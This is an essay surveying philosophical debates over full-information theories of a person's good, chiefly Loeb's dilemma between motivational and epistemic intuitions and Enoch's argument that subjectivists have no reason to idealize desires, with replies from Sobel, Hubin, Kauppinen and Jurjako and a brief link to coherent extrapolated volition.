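# Don Loeb and David Enoch against idealized-desire theories of value

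## Full-information theories and Loeb's case against them

A person's good, or well-being, is whatever makes their life go well for them, which may differ from what makes it admirable or useful to other people. Many theories tie a person's good to their desires. The most influential of these, called full-information theories, hold that what is good for a person is what they would want, or would want for their actual self, if fully informed. These theories depend on idealization, which means replacing a person's actual responses with those they would have under improved conditions, such as full information or freedom from errors of reasoning.

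In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Richard Hare and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed the theory. It still has supporters, and in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), Fumagalli argued for a closely related theory.

In "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), Don Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions and argues that the theories cannot satisfy them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that people who ground value in desires have no good reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Both arguments bear on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where their wishes would agree.

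### The trouble with actual desires

On the simplest desire theory, getting what you want is good for you. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of how this goes wrong. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, but he has no reason to do so. Someone can also have a reason to do what she has no desire to do. A woman with a decaying tooth may dread the drill so much that she has no wish to go to the dentist, even though she has good reason to go. Williams was writing about reasons for action, but the cases also apply to well-being, since drinking the petrol would not benefit the man and treatment would greatly benefit the woman.

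More information seems to fix both problems. If the man knew what was in the bottle, he would not want to drink it. If the woman could feel in advance what an untreated abscess is like, she would presumably want the appointment.

The petrol case is simpler than it looks because, as Sobel points out, the man's only mistake concerns the means to an end he already has. A theorist could handle the case by counting only what people want for its own sake, since he never wanted petrol for itself. In Sobel's own examples, information would change what the person wants for its own sake. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it on the first bite.

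### What kind of theory this is

Most full-information theorists are subjectivists. Subjectivism is the view that things are good for a person *because of* that person's own desires or similar attitudes. On this view, desires make things good for a person in the way that votes make a candidate the winner of an election, where there is no winner beforehand for the voters to detect. A thermometer, by contrast, measures a temperature that doesn't depend on the reading. Someone who thinks that well-informed people usually want what is good for them, in the way that a good thermometer usually reads correctly, may agree with the subjectivist about every particular case and still reject subjectivism.

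Response-dependence is the broader idea that facts of some kind consist in facts about people's responses. Colour is the usual model. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, writes that a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person in certain conditions, and by analogy a thing is good if it would look good to a certain kind of person in certain conditions. A theory of one person's good naturally takes that same person as the observer and being well informed as the condition.

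Internalism is the view that a person's good, or a person's reasons, must connect with what can motivate that person. It is a constraint on theories of the good, and one can accept it without being a subjectivist, for instance by holding that every real good is something anyone could come to care about. Railton accepted it because he thought a conception of someone's good that did not engage that person would be alienating. Internalism does not settle how tight the connection must be, and much of Loeb's argument depends on that question.

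### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

Sobel traces the theory to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, one option is better for a person than another if, moral considerations aside, the person would prefer it when fully acquainted with both. Sidgwick gave the idea its classic wording in *The Methods of Ethics*. On this reading, the desirable is what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to attain it. Sidgwick says explicitly that "desirable" here need not mean what the person *ought* to desire. A student who knows the hours, the pay and the failure rates of a surgical career has an intellectual forecast of it. For an emotional forecast, the student would also have to know what it is like to lose a patient.

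Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the forecast with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the relevant facts repeatedly, without anyone using praise, prestige or reward to influence the outcome. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a handout from Sally Haslanger's course *Moral Problems and the Good Life*, specifies that the person must be alert, the detail must be vivid, and there must be no doubt about its truth. Brandt also limited the facts to those available in principle through the science of the person's own time.

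Oddly, the procedure is not guaranteed to have any effect. The handout includes a fair question about whether exposure to truths corrects desires. If a fear of flying outlasts any number of vivid encounters with the accident statistics, it passes Brandt's test and counts as rational.

In Railton's 1986 version of the theory, what is good for a person is what that person, given full information and perfect rationality, would want their actual self to want. Philosophers call this idealized self an ideal advisor. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example. Lonnie feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. Fully informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, and so wants actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

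Railton asks what a person's fully informed counterpart would want for someone in that person's position, because what the counterpart would want *for herself* may be different. A woman lost in Lisbon could use a map, but her fully informed counterpart knows every street and doesn't need one. If the counterpart's wishes for herself settled what was good for the lost woman, the theory would wrongly imply that a map was not good for her.

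### Loeb's two intuitions

Critics of full-information theories have often given counterexamples in which a fully informed person wants something that plainly does that person no good. Defenders then adjust the definition. Loeb instead asks why the theory seems worth repairing, and finds two intuitions that make it seem so.

The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be able to motivate them. The epistemological intuition is that a person's good is what they would recognise as good if they were well placed to judge.

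A theory based on actual desires fits the motivational intuition perfectly, because you already want whatever it counts as good for you. But it does badly on the epistemological intuition, as the petrol drinker shows. A theory that lists goods for everybody, such as knowledge and friendship, has the opposite problem, because it conflicts with the motivational intuition when someone is indifferent to the goods on the list. The full-information theory seems to satisfy both intuitions. It still bases a person's good on their desires, but only on those they would have if they were in a position to know what they were desiring.

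Loeb's complaint is that the theory cannot deliver on both. MIT OpenCourseWare presents the complaint as a dilemma for Brandt and Railton, under the lecturer's own labels. The "Internalist Principle" is that how things go for a person depends to some substantial degree on what the person desires. The "Epistemic Principle" is that it depends to some substantial degree on how well the person knows and can integrate the facts. (Read literally, the second of these makes knowledge itself improve a life. Loeb's own intuition is about something else, namely the conditions under which a person's judgement counts.)

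The dilemma arises when the information a person lacks is hard to take in. The man with the petrol needs only one fact, which he can grasp at a glance, and afterwards he is still the man who wanted a drink. But to absorb some of the facts that bear on a life, a person may need a better memory, a quicker mind or a different range of feeling.

Rosati's paper, as Norlin reports it, contains a good example of this last kind. A woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp fully how much this hurts them, her advisor must be able to feel with them, which the woman cannot do. So the advisor wants her to be gentler, but the woman may not be moved by this at all. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to order the chocolate pie. The advisor's capacity to feel with the friends makes her a better judge,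 as the epistemological intuition requires, but it is also why her wishes may leave the woman unmoved.

Railton's theory faces this problem. On his account, what matters is the desires of what the handout calls "Super Me", so he can no longer explain why people are drawn to their own good by saying that it grows out of *their* desires.

Brandt's theory faces the other problem. Brandt stays close to the actual person by limiting the information to what the science of the day could supply and requiring only a process that a human being could more or less undergo. But this leaves out relevant facts. The medical knowledge of 1900, however vividly repeated, would not have shown a contented smoker of the time the link with lung cancer, so his desire to smoke might well have passed Brandt's test even though smoking was bad for him. Loeb himself objects, in a line Gwern quotes in the LessWrong post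 *Against utilitarianism*, that limiting the facts to the science of the subject's day gives "an implausibly relativized account of individual good".

One reply is to loosen the motivational intuition, so that a person's good need only be able to move them once they are informed. Sobel defends a link of roughly this kind against Enoch's argument that there is no reason to idealize. Railton's theory easily satisfies the looser intuition, because what the advisor wants for the woman can move the advisor. But a philosopher who believes that friendship is good for everyone, whether or not they want it, could just as readily say that anyone who fully appreciated friendship would be drawn to it. This weaker intuition therefore gives little support to desire theories over their rivals.

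Norlin treats whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them as an empirical question. Railton's partial answer is that people's wants can drift towards their interests through trial and error. Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want clear liquids whenever he is ill. This is plausible for drinks, but much less so for the woman who lacks the capacity her advisor relies on, because trying gentleness may bring her no benefit she can notice. The motivational intuition was also that a person's good *must* be able to move them, so finding that it usually does would not be enough.

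A more promising reply relies on the words "to some substantial degree" in the handout's two principles. If each principle requires only a substantial degree, a theory might take a middle position and satisfy both tolerably well. Norlin suggests one such position, on which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept the result. It may even give the right answer about the blunt woman, since gentleness is not obviously good for someone who can get nothing from it. The answer about the smoker depends on what "capable" means. If he was incapable of knowing what nobody in 1900 knew, his good again depends on when he happened to live.

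Loeb's argument shows that every choice of how much information to add sacrifices some motivation or some knowledge, though it does not show that the full-information theory is contradictory. The theory had been attractive because it seemed to honour both intuitions in full, without a choice between them. Anyone who held it for that reason has lost the reason, but someone who holds the two intuitions loosely can still accept a compromise.

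Zhuang raises a related problem for Railton about things people want for their own sake, such as music. If nobody else can tell what a man's advisor would want, the account risks circularity. If the answer comes from the man's present desires, his good depends on them, though Railton meant it to be independent. If it comes from desires he would have only when idealized, it does not engage him now.

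### One mind and every possible life

The dilemma assumes that a fully informed person is possible and concerns whether that person's desires would still represent the actual person. Several critics doubt that there could be such a person. According to Sobel, David Velleman (1988), Sobel himself (1994), and Rosati and Loeb (both 1995) argued that they could not see how to give anyone a perfect forecast of all the lives open to them.

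Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Suppose a young man has never kissed anyone and could have his first kiss with any of several people. His advisor has to know what each kiss would be like for him *as a first kiss*. But once the advisor has tried one, the next is no longer a first kiss, and the surprise and most of the nerves are gone. After thirty, the advisor knows a great deal about kissing but can't experience another kiss as the young man would, because the experiences meant to inform the advisor have changed what later ones are like.

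Gwern's post reconstructs the argument of Sobel's 1994 paper and distinguishes three ways one might try to escape it. The advisor could learn about each life from descriptions, but some things about an experience may be available only to those who have it. The advisor could live the lives one after another, but this "serial" model runs into the trouble with the kisses. Or the advisor could forget everything before starting each new life, so that each life's first kiss still feels like a first kiss. On this "amnesia" model, the advisor still has to compare the lives at the end. Verdicts reached from inside different lives may conflict, and something has to decide between them.

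Rosati's version of the worry is about character. Norlin describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either one. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable as to have no settled personality, and then it is hard to say whose preference would decide the matter. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating licorice does not give you new tastes. Velleman adds that a human being would need large psychological changes to know everything, and that many different changes would suffice. Two omniscient versions of the same man could therefore want different things for him.

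None of this proves that an ideal advisor is impossible. Norlin makes this point about Rosati's argument, which rests on the difficulty of imagining such a being. Gwern goes further and objects to any use of "laws of psychology" to rule one out, since human psychology is only one of many possibilities that physics allows. A mind built differently might hold what ours cannot, but it would also be very unlike any actual person's, and Loeb's motivational intuition would apply fully to it. According to Gwern, Loeb's own objections here are more practical. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and verdicts about what is good may keep changing with more information, in which case an advisor who knows almost everything could still be badly wrong.

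Gwern's main reply is that the advisor need not be infallible. Every moral theory requires agents to make judgements they can get wrong, and an argument that would refute all of them proves too much. This is a sensible answer for a theory on which informed desires merely *track* what is good, but it helps a subjectivist less. If the advisor's wishes constitute the young man's good, and the advisor has misjudged what a kiss would be like, then the young man's good rests on a mistake, as it did in the case of the petrol.

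A commenter under the same post suggests accepting some gaps. Nobody rejects a definition of baldness because it leaves a few cases undecided, and if some fully informed versions of a person favour one life while others favour another, perhaps neither life is better. This is reasonable if the gaps are few, but there may be many, because they arise wherever a choice changes the person making it, including choices about marriage, children and most careers.

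Sobel has since moved some way back towards the theory he criticised. Bramble, in a review of Sobel's 2016 collection *From Valuing to Value*, quotes a postscript in which Sobel is no longer sure that subjectivism needs so much experience in "a single consciousness". A series of pairwise comparisons between possible futures might be enough, without comparing every option with every other. Or we might not need to compare lives at all. We could work out how far a single life satisfies the preferences of the person living it, say 74 percent, and use that figure as the measure of how good the life is for them. Sobel calls theories of this second sort "isolatable".

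Bramble is unconvinced by either suggestion, and doubts that pairwise comparisons would yield even a tolerably detailed ranking of lives. Pairwise comparisons also leave the first-kiss problem unsolved. They reduce the amount an advisor has to hold in mind, but the problem arises with just two first kisses. An isolatable theory avoids it, since nobody has to experience more than one life, but loses most of the information. Bramble asks how someone's preferences about their own life could be informed enough to carry authority if they know little about the other lives they might have led. A person who has learned to want very little, and who has never seen anything else, could score well above 74 percent.

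## Enoch's argument that there is no reason to idealize

Loeb assumes that a subjectivist may appeal to the epistemological intuition, but Enoch doubts this. If a person's desires make things good for them, there seems to be nothing for a well-placed judge to recognise, and so no reason to prefer that judge's desires to the ones the person already has.

Enoch's target is wider than theories of well-being. Roderick Firth held that an act is right if an ideal observer, someone fully informed and impartial, would approve of it. Williams tied a person's reasons to what they could be moved to do if they deliberated soundly from their existing motives and without false beliefs. David Lewis held that something is valuable if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Like Railton's ideal-advisor theory, these views explain rightness, reasons or value in terms of the responses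 people would have in improved conditions.

### An argument by elimination

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch rules out the possible reasons for idealizing one at a time. His argument, in outline, is as follows.

1. A theory on which idealized responses settle what is good needs a reason for preferring them to actual responses.
2. The usual reason for improving the conditions of a response is that the response then becomes a better guide to some independent fact. On these theories there is no independent fact about what is good.
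3. It is not enough that idealizing brings a theory's verdicts into line with our judgements.
4. Our ordinary ways of justifying claims about value do not supply a reason either.
5. Nobody has offered any other reason.
6. So these theories have no reason to idealize that fits the concerns behind them.

Enoch allows an exception for revisionary accounts, which propose an improved concept of value rather than claiming to describe the one we have. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that idealized theories are extensionally adequate, meaning that they agree with our firm considered judgements about which things are good or which reasons people have. This is a large concession, since it sets aside every counterexample to full-information theories. He thinks that even a theory that got every case right would lack a reason for idealizing.

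Enoch thinks theories based on actual desires have the opposite problem. A subjectivist needs no special reason to appeal to actual desires, but doing so gives the wrong verdict in too many cases, such as that of the man about to drink petrol. The subjectivist therefore has to choose between a theory with a rationale and one with plausible verdicts.

Enoch argues by elimination. He rejects the reasons for idealizing that he finds in the literature and challenges defenders to produce another, so a single good reason that he missed would defeat his argument.

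### The watch

Enoch's main example is an ordinary watch. You can make it a better guide to the time by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Enoch then supposes that the watch's reading determined what time it was, in which case a flat battery would no longer be a fault. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch writes that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

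A real watch tracks the time, but the imaginary watch's reading constitutes the time, as votes constitute an election result. Better conditions make a response more accurate only if the response tracks something.

Railton's traveller Lonnie, for example, craves milk when clear liquids would help him. If clear liquids are good for Lonnie regardless of what he wants, then a better-informed Lonnie is a better judge of his own good, and it makes sense to consult him. But if wanting something is what makes it good for Lonnie, the informed Lonnie has not detected anything about his good that the actual Lonnie missed. They just want different things, and Railton needs a reason to count the informed Lonnie's wants and ignore the actual Lonnie's.

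Enoch limits what he concludes from the watch example. He writes that there would be no reason, "not this reason, anyway", to charge the battery. In a town where the time was by law whatever the town hall clock showed, a stopped clock could not be wrong. The council might still pay someone to wind it, because if it stopped at ten past four, the shops would never close. So the watch example rules out accuracy about the good as a reason for idealizing, but leaves open whether there are other reasons.

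### Why right answers are not enough

A defender might say that idealizing is justified because it makes the theory match our judgements. Once informed, Lonnie wants the right drink, and the person about to drink petrol no longer wants to. Enoch replies that many different theories could in principle match our judgements, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

We can easily make an absurd theory give the right verdicts. Take the theory that what is good for you is whatever your next-door neighbour wants for you. Its verdicts are terrible. If we idealize the neighbour, so that he knows everything about you and wants you to have exactly the things that make a life go well, the verdicts become flawless. But the theory is no more believable than before, because we still have no reason to think that your neighbour's wishes determine your good.

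Desire theorists have reasons for connecting a person's good with that person's desires. Enoch accepts that if those reasons were neutral between actual and idealized desires, the better verdicts of idealized theories would be "all the reason you need for idealization". But he thinks the reasons favor actual desires. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what that person does, and the person who acts is the actual one. Railton wanted a person's good to suit and engage that person as they are, not as their ideal advisor would be. According to Enoch, a theorist with these concerns turns to idealized desires only because actual desires give unacceptable verdicts. He calls the move ad hoc because the concerns that led to the theory do not support idealizing.

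Sobel doubts that this is why philosophers idealize. A standard complaint about full-information theories is that nobody knows what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted to rig a theory to deliver particular answers would hardly choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict. This is a fair point, but because nobody can check what the advisor would want, a defender of the theory can easily assume that the advisor would agree with them.

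Enoch argues that subjectivists have no reason to correct actual desires at all. Mark Johnston, Arthur Ripstein and Hallvard Lillehammer had earlier made a weaker charge, that the choice *among* idealizations is arbitrary. Williams asks only for the removal of false beliefs, Lewis for vivid imagination, and Railton for full information and perfect rationality. Ripstein argues that we cannot choose between such conditions without looking at the results they give, and that we need an independent standard to judge those results. Someone could accept these earlier criticisms and still think that actual desires need *some* correction.

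### Wanting the option as it really is

In his 2009 reply, Sobel offers a reason to idealize that he says Enoch overlooked. Information gives a person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Without that understanding, the person in a sense desires the option as they falsely imagine it, rather than the option itself. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart pictures a happy marriage to him, but a marriage to him would not be happy.

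Sobel explains the idea with a tasting to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have the taster cleanse her palate between samples and make sure she is equally hungry for each. They might vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. They can do all this double-blind, without aiming at a particular winner. Each precaution has the obvious purpose of giving the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the organisers can see this without any prior view about which flavour is or ought to be her favourite.

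The tasting differs from the watch because the taster first forms an impression of what each flavour is like and then prefers one. Her impression tracks something, since there is a fact about what pistachio is like for her. Her preference need not track anything, and a subjectivist can say that preferring pistachio is what makes it her favourite. Enoch's watch has only one reading, which either tracks the time or constitutes it, so the analogy leaves out the possibility that a person could have an accurate impression of an option and then make it good by wanting it. Sobel's reason for idealizing concerns only the accuracy of the impression, so it doesn't assume any independent fact about what is good, and Enoch's objection to the natural reason doesn't apply to it.

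The proposal also bears on Ripstein's complaint, because it gives some guidance about which idealization to choose. The right conditions are those that give a person an accurate forecast of the options. Sobel mentions another possible reason to idealize, in the spirit of Hume, that informed desires belong to a more rational person. He sets it aside because Williams and Lewis did not require full information, which they presumably would have if they had been aiming at greater rationality. Lillehammer had also objected that this reason relies on rationality, a normative notion that the subjectivist was supposed to explain.

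The accurate forecast works well as a reason to discard desires, as with the unhappy marriage, but it is less clear why it should add new ones. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to try it has no desire for pineapple at all, so she has no desire based on a false picture of it. The fact that an informed desire would be more truly *for* pineapple does not by itself explain why a desire she lacks should determine what is good for her. To explain that, Sobel must also claim that a desire she would have if informed is connected closely enough to who she is now.

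Sobel's proposal also faces a difficulty about what an accurate picture includes. Donald Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, describes a woman who loves the taste of tripe. If she were vividly aware of where tripe comes from, squeamishness alone would permanently end her desire for it. Hubin thinks it reasonable to say that she has a reason to eat the tripe and no reason to avoid it. But that awareness would give her a more accurate picture of the tripe, so on Sobel's proposal her resulting aversion seems to have more authority than her present desire.

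Sobel could reply that the only relevant information is what eating tripe would be like, and that the taste is the same whatever she knows about cows. This would give the right answer about tripe, but it would exclude too much in other cases. A husband whose wife is deceiving him may want his marriage to continue, and may enjoy it from beginning to end. He lacks information about her deceit, not about how the marriage will feel. Sobel himself asks for an accurate understanding, "phenomenological and otherwise", which includes the wife's deceit but also the origin of the tripe.

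### Whether subjectivists start from actual desires

Sobel has so far accepted, for the sake of argument, that a subjectivist starts from actual desires and needs a special reason to depart from them. He then denies this. If he is right, Enoch's argument fails even without the accurate forecast, because Enoch has said that good verdicts would be reason enough to idealize for anyone who started out neutral.

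Sobel points out that Railton wanted to avoid a conception of a person's good that was *intolerably* alienating. A good can meet that standard even if the person doesn't already want it. If I would like butter pecan ice cream if I tried it, then it suits me, even if I have never thought about it. Parents tell children to try something because they might like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because any desire based on the answer would seem alien.

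Sobel has a simpler argument about Williams, who required that a reason be *capable* of motivating a person who deliberates soundly. Williams could not have required that a reason motivate the person as they actually are, because he wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by their own reasons, and the stronger requirement would rule this out.

Sobel also thinks that Enoch's starting point conflicts with its own rationale. If all actual desires count, so do those a person would gladly lose. An addict may experience the craving for a drug as a foreign force, and a theory that gives this craving the same standing as the addict's other desires does not obviously make the addict's good less alien to them. Rosati had suggested an intermediate position, on which the desires that count are those a person would have in conditions that the person, when sober and aware, regards as authoritative.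 Sobel would not adopt this proposal, but he thinks it does better than Enoch's at keeping a person's good from being alien to them.

These replies show that a person's good can include things they don't now want, so Sobel has defeated the claim that only actual desires will do. They don't show that the connection between a person and their good survives every amount of idealization. In Sobel's examples, the informed person differs from the actual one only by having tasted some ice cream or talked to a local, which is too small a change to make them a stranger to themselves. But the blunt woman in Rosati's example would need a capacity for feeling that she does not have. Enoch can still ask how far from the actual person a subjectivist may go.

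In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answers Sobel, whose arguments did not persuade him. He begins by observing that philosophers who reduce normative facts to facts about our responses rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead privilege some. Stated this way, the complaint covers more than idealization, because a theorist who uses only actual desires but leaves some of them out must also explain why.

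### Hubin's alternative

Hubin is one such theorist. Writing about reasons for action, he rejects idealized desires, partly because of cases like the tripe, and relies on people's actual desires. But he counts only basic desires, those that do not derive from another desire together with a belief.

His example is the gullible Gil, who wants Gwendolyn's attention. Gil learns that she likes muscular men, sees a comic-book advertisement for a bodybuilding course, and wants to buy the course, which is useless. If every actual desire gave a reason, Gil would have a reason to buy it. Hubin says he has none, since his desire for the course derives from his desire for Gwendolyn's attention and a false belief that the course will help him get it. The same goes for the petrol drinker, and neither verdict depends on idealized desires.

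Enoch answered an earlier statement of this view in a footnote, which Sobel quotes. He asks why some desires should count and others not, and says that the challenge to Hubin is "exactly analogous" to the one idealizers face. This seems too quick, because Gil's desire for the course is only his desire for Gwendolyn's attention, directed by his beliefs towards a particular purchase. Leaving it out does not overrule Gil, who, as Hubin notes, wants to know how to get the muscles and has no interest in doing whatever he merely *thinks* would produce them.

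A restriction among the basic desires themselves is harder to defend. Hubin too sees some reason for one, because people have desires with which they do not identify. He considers grounding reasons only in what a person values, but that would imply that nobody has a reason to act on an innocent whim. He ends up favouring a version on which people have reason to satisfy all their desires except those that conflict with their values. Enoch's question does apply to this version, so Hubin has to explain why a person's values should prevent conflicting desires from providing reasons.

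The woman wanted the marriage to her sweetheart for its own sake, but was disappointed afterwards. According to Sobel, Hubin would say that her disappointment is a sign that she never had a basic desire for *that* marriage. Hubin's discussion of W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" shows how this might work. Mr White uses a magic paw to wish his dead son alive again, and what comes to the door is apparently a mangled corpse brought back to life. Hubin says that Mr White got what he wished for but not what he wanted, because his desire was always more specific than his words. Similarly, perhaps the woman only ever wanted a happy marriage to her sweetheart.

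This gives information a role that Enoch could accept. When we ask what Mr White would say if he saw his son at the door, we are trying to find out what he already wants. His imagined response tracks an actual desire, so it makes sense to improve the conditions, just as it makes sense to charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time. The actual desire then determines what he has reason to do.

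It is hard to say what makes his desire so specific, since Mr White may never have thought about what condition his son would return in. If it is specific only because he *would* recoil at the sight, then Hubin's theory relies on a hypothetical response after all and is closer to Sobel's than it looks. Hubin needs something in Mr White's present state of mind that already excludes the corpse. This is easy to believe of a loving father, but it is much harder to believe that everyone's present desires already settle questions about careers and marriages they have never imagined.

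Unlike Hubin, Dale Dorsey argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealization, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can be. Mr White's case suggests one such difference, between conditions that reveal what a person already cares about and conditions that give the person new concerns. An argument for using the first kind of condition would not automatically support using the second. So if Dorsey is right, Enoch is wrong to claim that subjectivists have no reason at all to idealize, but full-information theorists can't simply adopt Dorsey's reason.

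### Idealizing to stay out of trouble

Even if Sobel's appeal to accurate forecasts succeeds, its range is limited. Antti Kauppinen objects in *Fittingness and Idealization* that it could explain at most one part of a theory of well-being and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. Firth's ideal observer, for example, must be impartial, and impartiality is not a matter of having a more accurate picture of anything. Sobel can fairly answer that Enoch claimed a single objection defeats the whole family of theories, so one exception is enough to refute that claim, but this would still leave Firth without a reason for his idealization.

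Kauppinen finds a more general reason in Hume and Adam Smith. When we act on our immediate responses, we get into trouble *by our own standards*. We quarrel with people who don't share our interests, grow bored, fall ill, or end up with garish wallpaper. To avoid this, we learn to discount some responses and defer to others. An impartial perspective helps people with competing aims get along, and an informed one helps each person get what they want for themselves over time. Kauppinen holds that a perspective is ideal when adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid the relevant kind of trouble.

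The council wound the town hall clock for this reason. They thought a stopped clock would be a nuisance, not that it would be inaccurate. Kauppinen can likewise agree with Enoch that uncorrected desires do not misrepresent an independent fact about value, and still have a reason to correct them. The trouble is outcomes that actual people do not want, so the reason also starts from the actual person, as Enoch says a subjectivist's concerns should.

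It may not lead as far as a full-information theory, however. Kauppinen describes people gathering information and considering the future effects of what they do, and says that these moves, "taken to the limit", define the prudential point of view. But people may stop having the trouble that justifies these moves long before they reach the limit. The woman who loves tripe has no such trouble, and if she learned in vivid detail where it came from, she would lose a meal she enjoys and gain nothing she wants. Avoiding practical trouble gives her a reason to check whether the tripe is fresh, but not to defer to what she would want if she knew everything about it.

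## Whether ordinary practice can justify idealizing

People already correct their desires when they want to know whether something would be good for them. A couple who dream of running a farm might spend February on one before they sell their flat. If they come home no longer wanting to farm, their friends will take their new view of farming more seriously than the old one. Lewis and others saw habits like this as a reason to idealize.

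Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In Sobel's statement of the argument from practice, when we are unsure whether an option is good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we assume that this improves our beliefs about what we have reason to do. We also give desires more authority when we form them in conditions closer to ideal. A subjectivist can explain all this by saying that value consists in the responses we would have if we were perfectly acquainted with the options. Idealizing then needs no separate defence, because it only extends to ideal conditions what people already do.

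Enoch is willing to accept this description of what people do, but he thinks the subjectivist has the wrong explanation of it.

### The Ideal Prophet

Enoch imagines some theorists of religion who don't believe in God or anything else supernatural. They propose that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as required. They describe both the sensing and the ideal conditions, which might include fasting and solitude, in terms a psychologist could accept.

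The theorists have to explain why a fasting prophet's sense of duty counts when a drunken prophet's does not. They can't answer that fasting helps the prophet hear God, since they think there is nothing to hear. But they can point out that believers themselves defer to the fasting prophet. They might say the best explanation for this deference is that being religiously required is just a matter of what such a prophet would sense.

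Enoch calls this a non sequitur. The believers think that God has issued commands and that fasting helps a prophet detect them. These beliefs explain their choice of prophets, whether or not God exists. The theorists instead explain that choice by a doctrine the believers do not hold.

Enoch thinks subjectivists make the same mistake about value. When the couple go to the farm, they think they are finding out whether farming would be good for them. In a passage that Kauppinen quotes, Enoch writes that the best explanation of our practice is our belief, "false though it may be", that full imaginative acquaintance helps us track "an independent order of value-facts". Subjectivists reject this belief, so Enoch argues that they cannot appeal to a practice that rests on it.

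### What people assume about value

The parallel depends on the premise that people who talk about value assume, perhaps without noticing, that facts about value are independent of our responses. The matching premise about religion is obviously true because believers profess their belief in God, but people don't profess a belief in independent facts about value. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, observes that belief in God is an essential part of religious practice, whereas Enoch has yet to show that belief in independent facts is an essential part of talking about reasons.

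Taste is a difficult case for Enoch's premise. Few people think there is a fact about your favourite wine apart from what you like, yet people still avoid judging a wine just after brushing their teeth. So improving the conditions for a judgment doesn't by itself show that people believe in independent facts. Enoch needs a further reason to think that choosing a career, unlike tasting wine, involves trying to discover such facts. This is easy to believe about moral questions, but much less clear about what is good for a particular person, which is what full-information theories are about.

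### The comparison with colour

In one of his two replies to Enoch, Jurjako grants for the sake of argument that people think of reasons as independent of our responses, just as they think of colours as belonging to objects regardless of how anyone sees them. But science has given us grounds to change our minds about colour. Hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, while wavelengths of light form a line. Lights of different wavelengths can look the same to one person, and people can differ in how they see the same light, so we can't match each colour with its own wavelength. Jurjako notes that some philosophers still think colours could be objective, but he finds it reasonable to say that a thing is red because it tends to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions.

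Suppose someone sees a car under orange light and is inclined to call it blue, but waits to see it in daylight before deciding. She then reads the science and comes to believe that a car's colour consists in how it looks in normal conditions. Jurjako thinks she has no reason to trust checking in daylight any less, since her new theory supports it.

Enoch holds that when we treat one thing as a sign of another, we think of the second as independent of the first. Jurjako replies that the fact we are looking for need only be independent of the *procedure* we use to find it. How the car looks tonight is evidence of how it would look at noon but doesn't determine it, even though both are facts about how the car looks to people. Similarly, what the couple want after a month on the farm may be evidence of what they would want if they knew everything about farming. So someone who thinks value depends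 on responses can still say that getting better informed helps people track it.

This explains why someone who already accepts that daylight determines colour should look at the car in daylight. Enoch asks why daylight should determine colour at all. If a car's colour were the way it looks under orange light, that person would have just as good a reason to look at it under an orange lamp.

Jurjako justifies judging colours in daylight by arguing that colour vision gave our ancestors an advantage by helping them recognise things such as food and mates, and that it does this most reliably in daylight. A similar reason for choosing full information is harder to find, because nobody has ever been fully informed. Jurjako requires only that a person be rational, which means roughly that she avoids defeating her own concerns and can pick up and use information from her surroundings. People are sometimes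 rational in this sense, so the comparison with colour supports his theory better than it supports Railton's, which appeals to a fully informed advisor.

Jurjako also admits that people differ far more in their preferences than in their colour vision. He sets this aside because his argument needs only the two theories to have the same structure. But this variation means that a theorist of value can't define normal conditions by what most people would agree on.

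### Room for error

In his other reply, Jurjako rejects Enoch's premise. He thinks people who talk about reasons assume only that they can be wrong about them. The man who drinks petrol believes he has a reason to drink it, and would see his mistake if he knew what was in the glass. Theorists include conditions such as rationality and correct information to allow for mistakes like his. Jurjako distinguishes this from adjusting a theory until it gives the verdicts we want, because the aim is to make error possible without deciding in advance which reasons people have. Realists and subjectivists can both accept that people make such errors.

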